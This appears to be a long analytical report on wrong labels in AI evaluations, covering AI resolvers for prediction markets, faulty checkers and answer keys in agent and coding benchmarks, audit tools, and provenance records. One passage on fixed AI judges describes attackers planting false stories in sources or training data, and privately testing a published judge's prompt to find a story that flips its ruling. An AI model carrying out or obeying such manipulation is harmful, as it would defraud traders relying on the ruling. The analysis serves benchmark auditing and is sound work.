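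The need for escalation also varies by topic. The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 92.9 percent of sports questions but only 66.1 percent of cryptocurrency questions and 58.0 percent of company questions. Someone resolving mostly sports questions would need fewer human checks, but automation might save little work on a benchmark about corporate announcements.

Kota also suggests letting the models decline to answer, because they had to choose "yes" or "no" even when the packet contained nothing useful, and an unsupported guess could look like a considered ruling. UMA's own AI resolver can answer "Too Early". It costs about half a cent per question, but its accuracy is unclear because Kota gives approximately 90 percent in one place and 78 percent in another.

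### Agreement with UMA on disputed markets

Disputed markets are a harder test because people have already disagreed about them. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected data on 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found disputes in 558, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. They asked five AI models with web access to settle each one under Polymarket's rules, and took each model's most common answer from three attempts.

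| Model | Agreement with the final outcome | Same answer in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models are practically tied, since only four questions separate the first from the third. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, as GPT-4o Search Preview gave more consistent answers across repeated runs than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often.

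The agreement rates may be too high. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but their searches could still return later pages. A model that found a news report of the ruling could have copied the ruling. A stricter test would remove later pages from the search results, as Kota did with a date filter.

Token holders may not have voted on all 259 markets. In the typical history that Wen and colleagues print, a proposal is followed by a dispute, a second proposal and a final outcome. Under Polymarket's current rules, a market with that history settles because nobody challenges the second proposal. For such markets, the models' answers were matching one proposer's unchallenged answer rather than the result of a vote.

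Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from the wording of the rules. They used 549 markets that had disputes and 549 that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 57 percent, and GPT-4o was worse than chance, at 40 percent.

Even Claude's result would have little practical use. It identified 34 percent of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the others. In the full collection, only about 0.4 percent of events had disputes. At that rate, Claude would flag about a fifth of all markets, and only about one in 150 of the flagged markets would later be disputed.

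Wen and colleagues' test does not establish their conclusion that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports and that wording plays no decisive role. The models may have failed to notice ambiguous wording, which clearly mattered in the Iran market. It also mattered in a market worth more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, which settled "No" although the BBC and other outlets had described his outfit as one. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that disputes were much rarer when a contract settled on an automated price feed, which suggests that at least some features of a contract help predict disputes.

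Chainlink's test of GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes was larger, but the company has a commercial interest in AI resolvers. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports that the system was 89.3 percent accurate overall, with 99.7 percent accuracy on sports questions, 85.0 percent on cryptocurrency questions and 84.3 percent on political ones. The system had difficulty with questions that required counting events over a period, such as how many times Elon Musk had posted about Dogecoin in March.

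Every market in Chainlink's test had more than $100,000 in trading volume. Such markets tend to get more news coverage, which makes them easier to resolve. Kota adds that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have learned about in training. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how the system would do on obscure or recent questions. Vass and colleagues doubt that having models vote will be enough, because models increasingly share training data and may share biases.

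### When the exchange's ruling is the mistake

All three tests treat the exchange's ruling as the truth. On the Strategy contract, a model that read the company's filing and the original rule would answer "Yes", which the seller's own dates support, but the tests would mark it wrong and give credit to a model that answered "No" because of Polymarket's later note. According to Galaxy, UMA's voters treat such notes as binding and have never overturned one. Agreement with UMA may therefore partly measure how willing a model is to follow the platform's notes.

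Wrong rulings distort a model's score just as wrong marks do on an agent benchmark. A model scores 90 percent if it answers every question correctly but a tenth of the rulings are wrong, or if every ruling is correct but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong. DeepSeek's 89.58 percent on disputed markets fits either case, or a mix of the two. If a tenth of the rulings are wrong, a model that repeats all of the exchange's mistakes and makes none of its own scores 100 percent but is right only 90 percent of the time.

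DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on only 27 markets, so a reviewer could examine each one and judge which answer was right, without knowing which came from the model and which from UMA. At 55 minutes per market, the longest that Bosse and colleagues' expert spent on any question, this would take about 25 hours. The reviewer would also need to check a random sample of the markets on which DeepSeek and UMA agreed, because both could be wrong.

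Kota's escalation rule needs the same check. Some of the 12 apparent errors among the confident, unanimous answers could be Kalshi's mistakes, and some of the 551 apparent successes could be wrong if Kalshi and the models relied on the same false report. Kalshi's rulings may well be more accurate than UMA's on disputed markets, but none of these tests measures either one's error rate.

For a forecasting benchmark, the simplest precaution is to remove disputed markets or have someone review them. At the rate Wen and colleagues found, this would affect only about one market in 250. Removing them would discard some correct rulings on difficult questions, so review is better when there are only a few. Neither approach would catch undisputed mistakes like the one in the baseball market. The benchmark's maintainers could also correct the Strategy label to "Yes", even though Polymarket cannot reverse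 a payout once UMA has finalized it.

### Choosing an AI judge before trading starts

In an essay for a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, Hall proposes a way to prevent late changes to the rules. The creator of a contract would choose a particular version of an AI model, write the exact prompt and list the information sources it could use. A blockchain would record all of this before trading began. At settlement, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would decide who got paid.

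The main advantage is that traders could inspect the judge before betting, and nobody could add a note afterward. The model would also have no financial stake in the result, unlike some of UMA's voters. Similar conflicts arise outside cryptocurrency. Hall points out that committees of major market participants face similar criticism when they vote on whether a borrower has defaulted, which determines the payout on credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default.

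Hall acknowledges that models make mistakes, but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can account for its known weaknesses. This is a reasonable defense for a market, where people agree to the terms in advance, but it does not help a benchmark that reuses the outcomes. If a judge reliably answers "no" when evidence is hard to find, traders will lower their prices, and both the prices and the benchmark's labels will understate how often hard-to-verify events happen.

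The judge would probably also be less predictable than Hall hopes. In Wen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V3.1 gave different answers across its three attempts on about one disputed market in eight. On those markets, a single run could decide the payout by chance. Taking the most common answer from many runs would reduce this problem but would not correct an error that the model makes nearly every time. And if a contract lasts for years, the developer could stop offering the chosen model before the contract is resolved.

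The contract would also have to specify when the judge runs. A judge run on the Strategy contract at midnight on 31 May would have found no announcement and probably returned "No". If it had run the next afternoon under the original rule, it could have found the filing and returned "Yes". Fixing the model and prompt would have kept Polymarket from adding its note, but the creator would still have had to decide how long to wait for evidence.

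Hall also worries that someone might plant a false story in a source the judge reads, or try to influence the model's training data long before the contract exists. Hall considers both harder than bribing a voter, and recommends using varied sources so that no single one decides the result. Another concern is that traders would find it hard to compare contracts if each used a different model and prompt, so Hall suggests starting with small stakes and gradually agreeing on standard judges.

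Publishing an AI judge's model and prompt in advance creates another risk, because an attacker could run them privately, try different false stories, and publish only the one that changed the answer. This is harder to do against a committee of people. An AI judge that relied on a single map or weather station would also have accepted the false advance in Myrnohrad or the temperature spike in Paris as readily as a person did, unless its instructions required it to look for conflicting evidence.

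## Agent benchmarks with wrong reference answers and checkers

The builders of an agent benchmark have to supply the correct results, because no outside authority publishes them for tasks like editing a spreadsheet or fixing a program. They provide either a stored reference answer or a checker, a program that inspects the agent's output. That answer or checker becomes the trusted source for every score, and the way to test it is to review individual verdicts by hand.

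### Failed runs that had succeeded

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents operated websites or desktop software much as a person would. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that in 16 runs (10.7 percent), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work. In another seven (4.7 percent), the task was impossible. In total, 15.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong (95 percent interval, 10.4 to 22.0 percent).

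| Benchmark | Failures examined | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (research on the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

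The errors reflect how each benchmark works. WebArena often compares the text of an answer with a reference, and it marked an agent's correct list of five book recommendations as wrong. OSWorld inspects the final state of a virtual computer, and its checkers rejected valid solutions that the builders had not foreseen. One of its tasks was to report the battery level of a machine that had no battery. AssistantBench depends on the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

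WorkArena's checkers look up particular records and fields, which leaves less room for dispute. But 24 runs are too few to show that the checkers make no errors. If one in ten of their failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors 8 percent of the time.

Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *WebChoreArena* that about 20 percent of WebArena's tasks had ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task was to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The agent bought a product with a 100 percent rating but was marked as failing, because the reference answer was that the site could not sort by rating and had too many products to check.

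Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, judged all 150 runs using the agents' recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed. The models usually disagreed about why the agent failed rather than whether it failed. The final verdicts on the other 46 runs are based only on the two models' agreement.

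On the 104 runs that all the judges reviewed, Claude called 7.7 percent of the benchmark's verdicts wrong, while one group of people called 20.2 percent wrong. The interval around 15.3 percent accounts only for sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What this does to a score

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. If 10.7 percent of its 60 failures were good work, it completed about six more tasks, and its true score is about 46 percent. If another 4.7 percent of the failures came from broken tasks, removing those tasks leaves about 97 and raises the score to about 48 percent.

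This calculation assumes that the agent deserved all 40 passes. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their results don't measure how many passes were undeserved. If 16 percent were, they would roughly offset the six rejected successes, and the agent's true score would be about 40.

Some passes are doubtful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and they would have rejected many of them. But this is a stricter standard than the benchmark's, since a maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written.

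The share of failures that are undeserved also rises as agents improve. Suppose faulty checkers make 6 of a benchmark's 100 tasks impossible to pass. Those 6 tasks account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that passes 40 tasks, but half the failures of one that passes 88.

### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified reached this point in early 2026. It has 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, and the checker runs hidden tests that came with the original human fix. Three software developers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, mentions on its *SWE-bench Verified* page an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors.

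OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed. Even if all the other tasks are sound, though, the 82 flawed ones are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, well above the earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

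In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the description did. The original fix for one mathematics library had solved three problems, but the task described only the third. Models that fixed that problem failed the tests for the other two.

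The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the flawed tasks could have accounted for most of the unsolved ones. Some flawed tasks could still be solved, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost unsolvable. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced it. When tests require something the task never mentions, an agent that remembers the published solution has an advantage over one that is only good at programming.

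OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30 percent of the tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier independent check of the whole set, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve's figure counts verdicts rather than tasks, so it need not match the others.

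### Reference values that nobody could reproduce

The flaws in SWE-bench Verified were mostly in its tests. ELT-Bench also has wrong reference values. Agents in this benchmark must copy data from several sources into a central database and then calculate new tables from that data. A table passes only if its columns match the reference.

In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) started with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed 46 of 203 tables (22.7 percent). They examined 660 columns that did not match the reference values. For each column, a second AI agent tried to write a database query that would reproduce those values, and a data engineer reviewed its report.

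| Cause of mismatch | Columns |
|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | 442 |
| Right answer that the checker rejected | 156 |
| Ambiguous description | 32 |
| Wrong reference values | 30 |

When the checker rejected a right answer, the cause was often formatting. For example, the agent gave Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference answer was 4.41, with the percent sign left out. In other cases, the reference values themselves were wrong. One column was supposed to mark posts by the "most influential user". Its reference values fit only if that meant users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, although other users had scores above 87,000.

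Zanoli and colleagues made the checker accept equivalent formats and deleted the 30 columns with wrong values. The agent then passed 66 tables, or 32.5 percent. It would have passed 61 with only the checker fixed and 50 with only the columns deleted. Only 1.2 percent of the benchmark's columns had wrong values, but one such column can make the agent fail a whole table.

They deleted the 30 columns because they could not establish the right values. Three engineers wrote their own queries without seeing the reference or the AI agent's proposal. On average, any two of them got the same result for only 58 percent of the columns, and for six columns all three results differed. For the other 24, the AI agent's proposed correction matched the majority only ten times, so its corrections were also doubtful.

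These repairs could turn failures into passes but not the reverse, so a higher score was almost guaranteed. There is little evidence about undeserved passes. Engineers reviewed 15 of the 1,572 columns that both checkers had accepted, and agreed with the checkers on all 15.

The repaired checker may still be too strict. Engineers reviewed 15 columns that it continued to reject and considered at least seven equivalent to the reference. The published account is inconsistent, because it also says the engineers disagreed with the checker on all 15. Either way, some of the 442 supposed agent mistakes were probably correct answers.

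### Checks that repeat the key's mistakes

A benchmark builder can try to verify an answer key by rerunning the program that produced it. This catches copying mistakes, but if the program is wrong, the second run gives the same wrong answer.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found wrong reference answers when they audited nine benchmarks that test whether AI models can apply written rules to individual cases. In RuleArena Tax, a program calculates the reference answers by working through a tax form. On one line of the form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program didn't replace negative results with zero. In one case it carried forward 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and concluded that the taxpayer was due a refund of $387. Following the form gives a tax bill of $703.

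Restoring the missing step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. An independent program written from the form could have exposed the error.

Errors in an answer key can also spread into later questions. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some of its reference answers as already solved steps. In one case, the supplied step listed $4,450 as the most a couple could protect of an $8,200 car, but the final reference answer protected the whole car. Xiao and Cai built 69 related cases with explicit assumptions about ownership and eligibility, and compared how three models did with the original steps, corrected steps and no steps.

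| Model | Right with original steps | Right with corrected steps | Right with no steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Each figure comes from a single attempt per case, so differences of a few cases mean little, but Haiku's improvement of 18 is too large to dismiss. Most of Haiku's errors were in cases where trusting the original steps would change the answer.

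The largest scoring error was in LegalBench, whose tax questions ask for an amount in dollars. Its scorer deletes decimal points before reading the number, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It accepts an answer *p* if

|*p* / (*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

where *r* is the reference amount. This allows an error of about 10 percent. When the right answer is zero, however, *p* would have to lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and the scorer reads only whole numbers. No answer could pass.

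Correcting both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 right answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the same responses and reference answers. GPT6 Luna went from first place to last, though only four answers separated the three models afterward. A score of 9 percent on questions that strong models should find manageable was a good reason to check the scorer first.

Two errors can also cancel out. In DeonticBench, a reference program counted the exemption for a taxpayer's father twice and omitted the taxpayer's own. Each exemption was worth $2,000, so the total was right and the program passed. The same program could give a wrong answer for a taxpayer without a dependent.

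Xiao and Cai found undeserved passes too. One task in TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. They submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget, and received full credit. In WorkArena++, an extension of the WorkArena benchmark, a task allowed at most one hour between appointments, but the checker accepted gaps of up to 24 hours. Xiao and Cai constructed these test cases themselves, so nobody knows how often real agents benefit.

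Some labeling errors can be detected without outside evidence. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether an agent's actions broke a policy. The test set contains 60 groups of identical questions with conflicting labels, so any model that gives identical questions the same answer must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong.

The audit did not choose the nine benchmarks at random, and it relied on AI models rather than domain experts to help interpret the rules. Its counts are therefore weak evidence of how common such errors are in other benchmarks.

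### How a wrong fact gets into the key

A program can recalculate a tax bill, but many answer keys depend on facts about the outside world. A fact copied from a web page may be wrong from the start or go out of date later. Checking the page again won't reveal an original error, because the page still matches the key. It will reveal an outdated fact only if someone has updated the page, and nobody had updated Roku's headquarters on Wikidata.

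Benchmark builders have mostly tried to address outdated answers. WebWalker relies on volunteers to submit corrections when pages change, according to Miyai and colleagues. GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, limits some questions to a fixed period, such as January to May 2018. This keeps a correct answer from going out of date, but the reference answer can still be wrong if the page it came from was wrong during that period.

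Reference programs can also contain wrong facts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from BIXBench, a test of biological data analysis, that wrongly treated the gene FAM138A as coding for a protein. Another BIXBench question asks about jackdaws, but its stored answer appears to be about zebra finches.

The best-known factual test with these problems is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, used experts and its own software to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the answers (± 3.7 points), as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Published papers can also be wrong, so this figure may overstate the share of false answers.

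In the original review of Humanity's Last Exam, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. FutureHouse blames the incentives that the exam's builders gave to question writers.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they lacked the evidence or expertise to settle them. One revised answer concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. If the two models are identical, the second should in theory accept everything. The answer key gave a lower acceptance rate because its author had confused how the method works in theory with the effects of small rounding differences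 in computer hardware. The author had not copied this mistake from a source, so checking a source again would not have found it.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The models' results give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. For most of the models, the gain on the full set was about 26 percent of the gain on questions whose wording or answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a revision that could affect a score.

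Scores on the full set rose by 8 to 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4 to 48.2 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 from 24.9 to 36.4 percent. The seven models in the published results kept the same order, except that two previously tied models now had slightly different scores.

### Finding the errors

Reviewing every question this thoroughly takes a lot of work, so auditors usually begin with the ones that look suspicious. When several strong models give the same answer and the key gives another, the key may be wrong. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes how Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong used statistics to find questions that an unusual number of models got wrong, then had a language model examine them. Across nine benchmarks, 84 percent of the questions they flagged had real flaws, but this figure doesn't measure how many flaws they missed.

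How well this works depends on the benchmark. Suppose 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, and strong models unanimously reject 60 percent of the wrong answers and 4 percent of the right ones. A reviewer would have to check 6.8 percent of the questions, and fewer than half of those would have wrong answers in the key. The remaining wrong answers, 2 percent of the key, would go unreviewed. Models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kota found, so a unanimous rejection is a reason to check an answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

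A second approach looks for defects without having a model attempt the task. BenchGuard, a program by Tu and colleagues, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, checker and software setup, and asks it to find contradictions between them. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's builders later confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped validate the tasks. In one task, the instructions named the wrong data file. In another, they asked for chemical formulas in a text notation, but the checker looked for drug names.

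BIXBench provided a more independent test, because experts had already revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues and counted how many each arrangement of five AI models identified exactly.

| Arrangement | Issues found, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 |
| At least three of five models | 11 |
| At least two of five models | 15 |
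| Any of the five models | 20 |

A majority vote found fewer issues than the best model working alone. Voting makes sense for choosing an answer, but collecting every possible issue that any model flags is better when someone will review the results. The count of 20 also depends on how a language model matched findings to the experts' issues. Two other models, given the same material, produced counts of 19 and 17.

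Collecting every suspicion produces many false alarms. The five models reported 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the known issues. Only 24 of those looked like real contradictions, and they pointed to five distinct problems that the experts had apparently missed. The other 248, or 65 percent of all findings, were mostly general complaints, quibbles about defensible scientific choices, or minor requests for clarification. The audit cost less than $15 in computing, and sorting through the unmatched findings took under an hour.

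These hit rates are weak evidence of how well BenchGuard finds false facts, because 21 of the 24 issues were instructions that left something out and only three were errors in a reference solution. BenchGuard compares the parts of a task with each other, so if the question, the key and the checker all rely on the same mistaken page, it will catch the error only if the model happens to have learned the correct fact.

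The last step is expert review, which can miss flawed tasks or flag sound ones. One BIXBench solution removed two samples from the data, although the instructions didn't mention this. All five models flagged the removal, but the experts had not marked it as a problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that people were more likely than the AI investigators to call a task broken in the company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Five engineers reviewed each task that the AI investigators had flagged. Each engineer formed an opinion before reading the AI analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with it.

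### Does repair favor the models that objected?

If auditors look for errors where strong models disagree with the answer key, the corrections may benefit those models, even if every correction is right.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 50 of the answers in its key are wrong. Models A and B each answer 80 percent of the questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On the questions where the key is wrong, half of each model's mistakes match the key. Before the key is repaired, each model scores 765, with 760 points from right answers on the sound questions and 5 from mistakes that match the key.

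A reviewer now examines every question on which A disagrees with the key and corrects any errors in the key. This fixes 45 of the key's 50 errors. On the other five, A made the same mistake as the key, so it keeps credit it didn't earn. A's score rises to 805 and B's rises to 796.5 on average, although both should be 800.

If the reviewer examines every question on which either model disagrees with the answer key, the only errors left are those where both models give the same wrong answer as the key. If the models' mistakes were independent, one such error would remain for every two audits. Real models share more mistakes than that, so the models chosen should include some from different developers and some weaker ones.

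The published repairs show no clear sign of this bias. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two leading models gained the least, and DeepSeek, which had been second to last, gained the most. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba and tested its model Qwen3-Max, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was ordinary. After the builders of ScienceAgentBench repaired the defects that BenchGuard had found, most of the scores that Tu and colleagues list rose, but one fell by almost two points.

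The evidence from ELT-Bench is less reassuring. Zanoli and colleagues tested the repairs on a second agent, whose score rose from 41 tables to 66, matching the first agent's. But both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AI auditor ran on another Claude model. An agent based on a different company's model would have been a better test.

Leaving a faulty key alone also biases scores toward models that share its mistakes or, like GPT-5.2, have memorized details that the task leaves out. In RuleArena Tax, Haiku 5.5 lost credit for one answer after the repair, because its own calculation error had happened to produce the original key's wrong total.

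Reviewers can reduce the bias by judging answers without knowing which model gave them, and by checking a random sample of questions on which the models agree with the key. In the example above, that sample is the only way to find the five errors that A shares with the key. Reviewers should also publish scores under both versions. Xiao and Cai point out that saved responses can be rescored when only the key or the scorer has changed. If the wording of a question has changed, the models must answer it again.

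## Recording where an answer came from

Correcting an answer key is much easier when its builders recorded where each answer came from. A provenance record holds that information for one label, so someone can later check the label, trace an error or replace a bad source.

### The record for one label

Suppose a benchmark asks whether more than 92 percent of the trains run by Eastmoor Rail, an invented company, will arrive on time in September 2026, according to the rail regulator's monthly table. The record for that question's label might look like this.

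| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Yes |
| Address | The web address of the regulator's punctuality table |
| Time of retrieval | 14 October 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Stored copy | The page exactly as the server sent it |
| Hash of the copy | 64 characters, beginning 7f3a |
| Data version | September 2026, first release |
| Passage | Row "Eastmoor Rail", column "On time": 92.3% |
| The source's own source | Arrival times that Eastmoor Rail sent to the regulator |
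| Resolver | The AI model's name and version, with its prompt |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. A matching hash therefore shows that the stored copy has not changed since someone calculated the hash. The maintainers should publish the hash straight away, because otherwise they could alter the copy later and calculate a new hash.

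The source's own source is often the hardest field to fill in, as it would be for the data brokers' house prices.

### When the source issues a correction

On 3 November the regulator replaces its table because Eastmoor Rail had left out cancelled trains. The corrected figure is 91.4 percent. The maintainers search their records for labels based on the first release and find 12. They also find five based on newspaper articles whose records list the regulator's table as their source. A search by web address alone would have missed those five.

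The maintainers resolve the 17 questions again using the corrected table. Four labels change from "yes" to "no". The other 13 stay the same, either because the corrected figure falls on the same side of the question's threshold or because the question's rule is to use the first release.

They then rescore the saved forecasts. If the benchmark has 500 questions, a forecaster who said 80 percent on each of the four questions has its penalty on each rise from 0.04 to 0.64, which raises its average Brier score by 0.0048. For a forecaster who said 30 percent on each, the penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.09, which lowers its average by 0.0032. The gap between them changes by 0.008, more than the 0.006 that separated GPT-5 from GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Bosse and colleagues.

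The same search helps with reader errors. If one version of an AI resolver turns out to misread a certain kind of table, the maintainers can list every label it produced and have another resolver read the stored copies, even if the live pages have changed. They should also keep the old labels so that others can reproduce the published scores.

### What copies, logs and signatures can show

A record might be evidence that a page contained a statement, that the page contained it at a particular time, or that the statement is true. The available tools help with the first two.

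**Web archives** such as the Wayback Machine provide dated copies made by an outside organization, which are better evidence than copies the maintainers made themselves. Such copies helped Opus answer the question about road safety grants. But an archive records only what its own software received, which may differ from what a visitor in another country saw. Parts of an archived page can come from different dates. A page can also change and change back between two matching captures, so an archive that captured ISW's map once a day could have missed the false advance in Myrnohrad.

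**W3C PROV** is a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013. It has terms for entities (such as a page, a passage or a label), activities (such as retrieving a page), agents (the people, organizations or programs responsible) and the links between them. In the railway example, the label has the link *wasDerivedFrom* to the regulator's first release, which has the same link to the company's arrival times. A program can follow these links back from two labels to find a shared origin, or forward from a corrected table to find the labels that depend on it. PROV is only a format, so a record written in it can still be false.

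**Signed data** comes with a code, called a signature, that the publisher calculates from the file using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so a person who keeps the file and its signature can later prove to someone else where the file came from. An ordinary secure web connection assures only the visitor that a page came from the right site.

| Evidence | The page said this | It said so at that time |
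|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' own copy, with a hash | Only if you trust the maintainers | Also needs trust, though an outside timestamp can show the copy existed by a given date |
| Copy in a web archive | Yes, to the archive's software | Yes, at the moment of capture |
| PROV record alone | No, it only states this | No, it only states this |
| Signed data | Yes, if the signature covers the passage | Only with a trustworthy timestamp |

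None of these shows that the statement is true. If the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport had signed every reading and someone had warmed the sensor, the station would still have signed 21.9°C, and the signature would have passed every check.

A valid signature rules out changes made after the reading left the station. Suppose 2 percent of a station's published readings are false, half because someone altered them afterward and half because the sensor was wrong. Discarding every reading with an invalid signature leaves 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1 percent, of the remaining readings false. Finding those requires other evidence, such as a neighboring station's readings.

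### Separating a wrong page from a wrong reading

The truth-discovery methods tested on stock and flight data estimate how often each source is right, but they assume that the computer has read the source correctly. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) dropped that assumption. It used facts that 16 Google programs, called extractors, had collected from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extractors introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so counting every wrong fact against the page would have made good websites look unreliable.

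The worked example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages list Obama's nationality as American, two list it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors misread some of the pages, and together they extract "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each. A method that treats each page-extractor pair as a separate source therefore produces a tie.

The new model starts by estimating what each page says. Each extractor has a probability *R* of reporting a value that is on the page and a probability *Q* of reporting one that is not. An extractor that reports the value adds

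ln *R* − ln *Q*

to a running total *t*, and one that does not report it adds

ln(1 − *R*) − ln(1 − *Q*)

which is negative for any extractor better than chance. If the value was equally likely to be on the page or not beforehand, the probability that it is there is 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

The best extractor has *R* = 0.99 and *Q* = 0.01, so it adds 4.6 when it reports a value and subtracts 4.6 when it does not. On one page, four extractors report "USA" and the total is 11.7, so the page almost certainly gives that value. On another, one poor extractor reports "USA" but better ones do not. The total is −9.4, so the model treats the report as a misreading.

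The model then estimates which value is true. If every page is 60 percent accurate and there are ten possible wrong values, the formula from the five-researcher example gives each page a weight of 10 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 15. "USA" scores 15⁴ = 50,625, "Kenya" scores 15² = 225, and the nine values that no page gives score 1 each. The probability of "USA" is therefore 50,625 / 50,859, or 99.5 percent.

Finally, the model updates its estimate of each page's accuracy:

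accuracy = Σ P(page says *v*) × P(*v* is true) / Σ P(page says *v*)

where the sums run over all the values *v* that any extractor reported from the page. A false value that the page probably never contained barely affects the result. The model updates the extractors' error rates in a similar way and repeats the whole process.

Dong and colleagues applied this to 2.8 billion extracted facts from more than two billion pages. Most pages supplied fewer than five facts, so one version pooled small pages from the same website. They used Freebase, a large database of facts, for the test answers. They counted a fact as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase listed only other values or if the fact was impossible, such as an athlete weighing over 1,000 pounds.

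In the table, the squared error is a Brier score, so lower is better. The ranking score measures how well the method ranks true facts above false ones, and higher is better.

| Method | Squared error | Ranking score | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages and extractors combined | 0.131 | 0.454 | 95.2% |
| Separated | 0.105 | 0.439 | 84.9% |
| Separated, small pages pooled | 0.090 | 0.449 | 93.9% |
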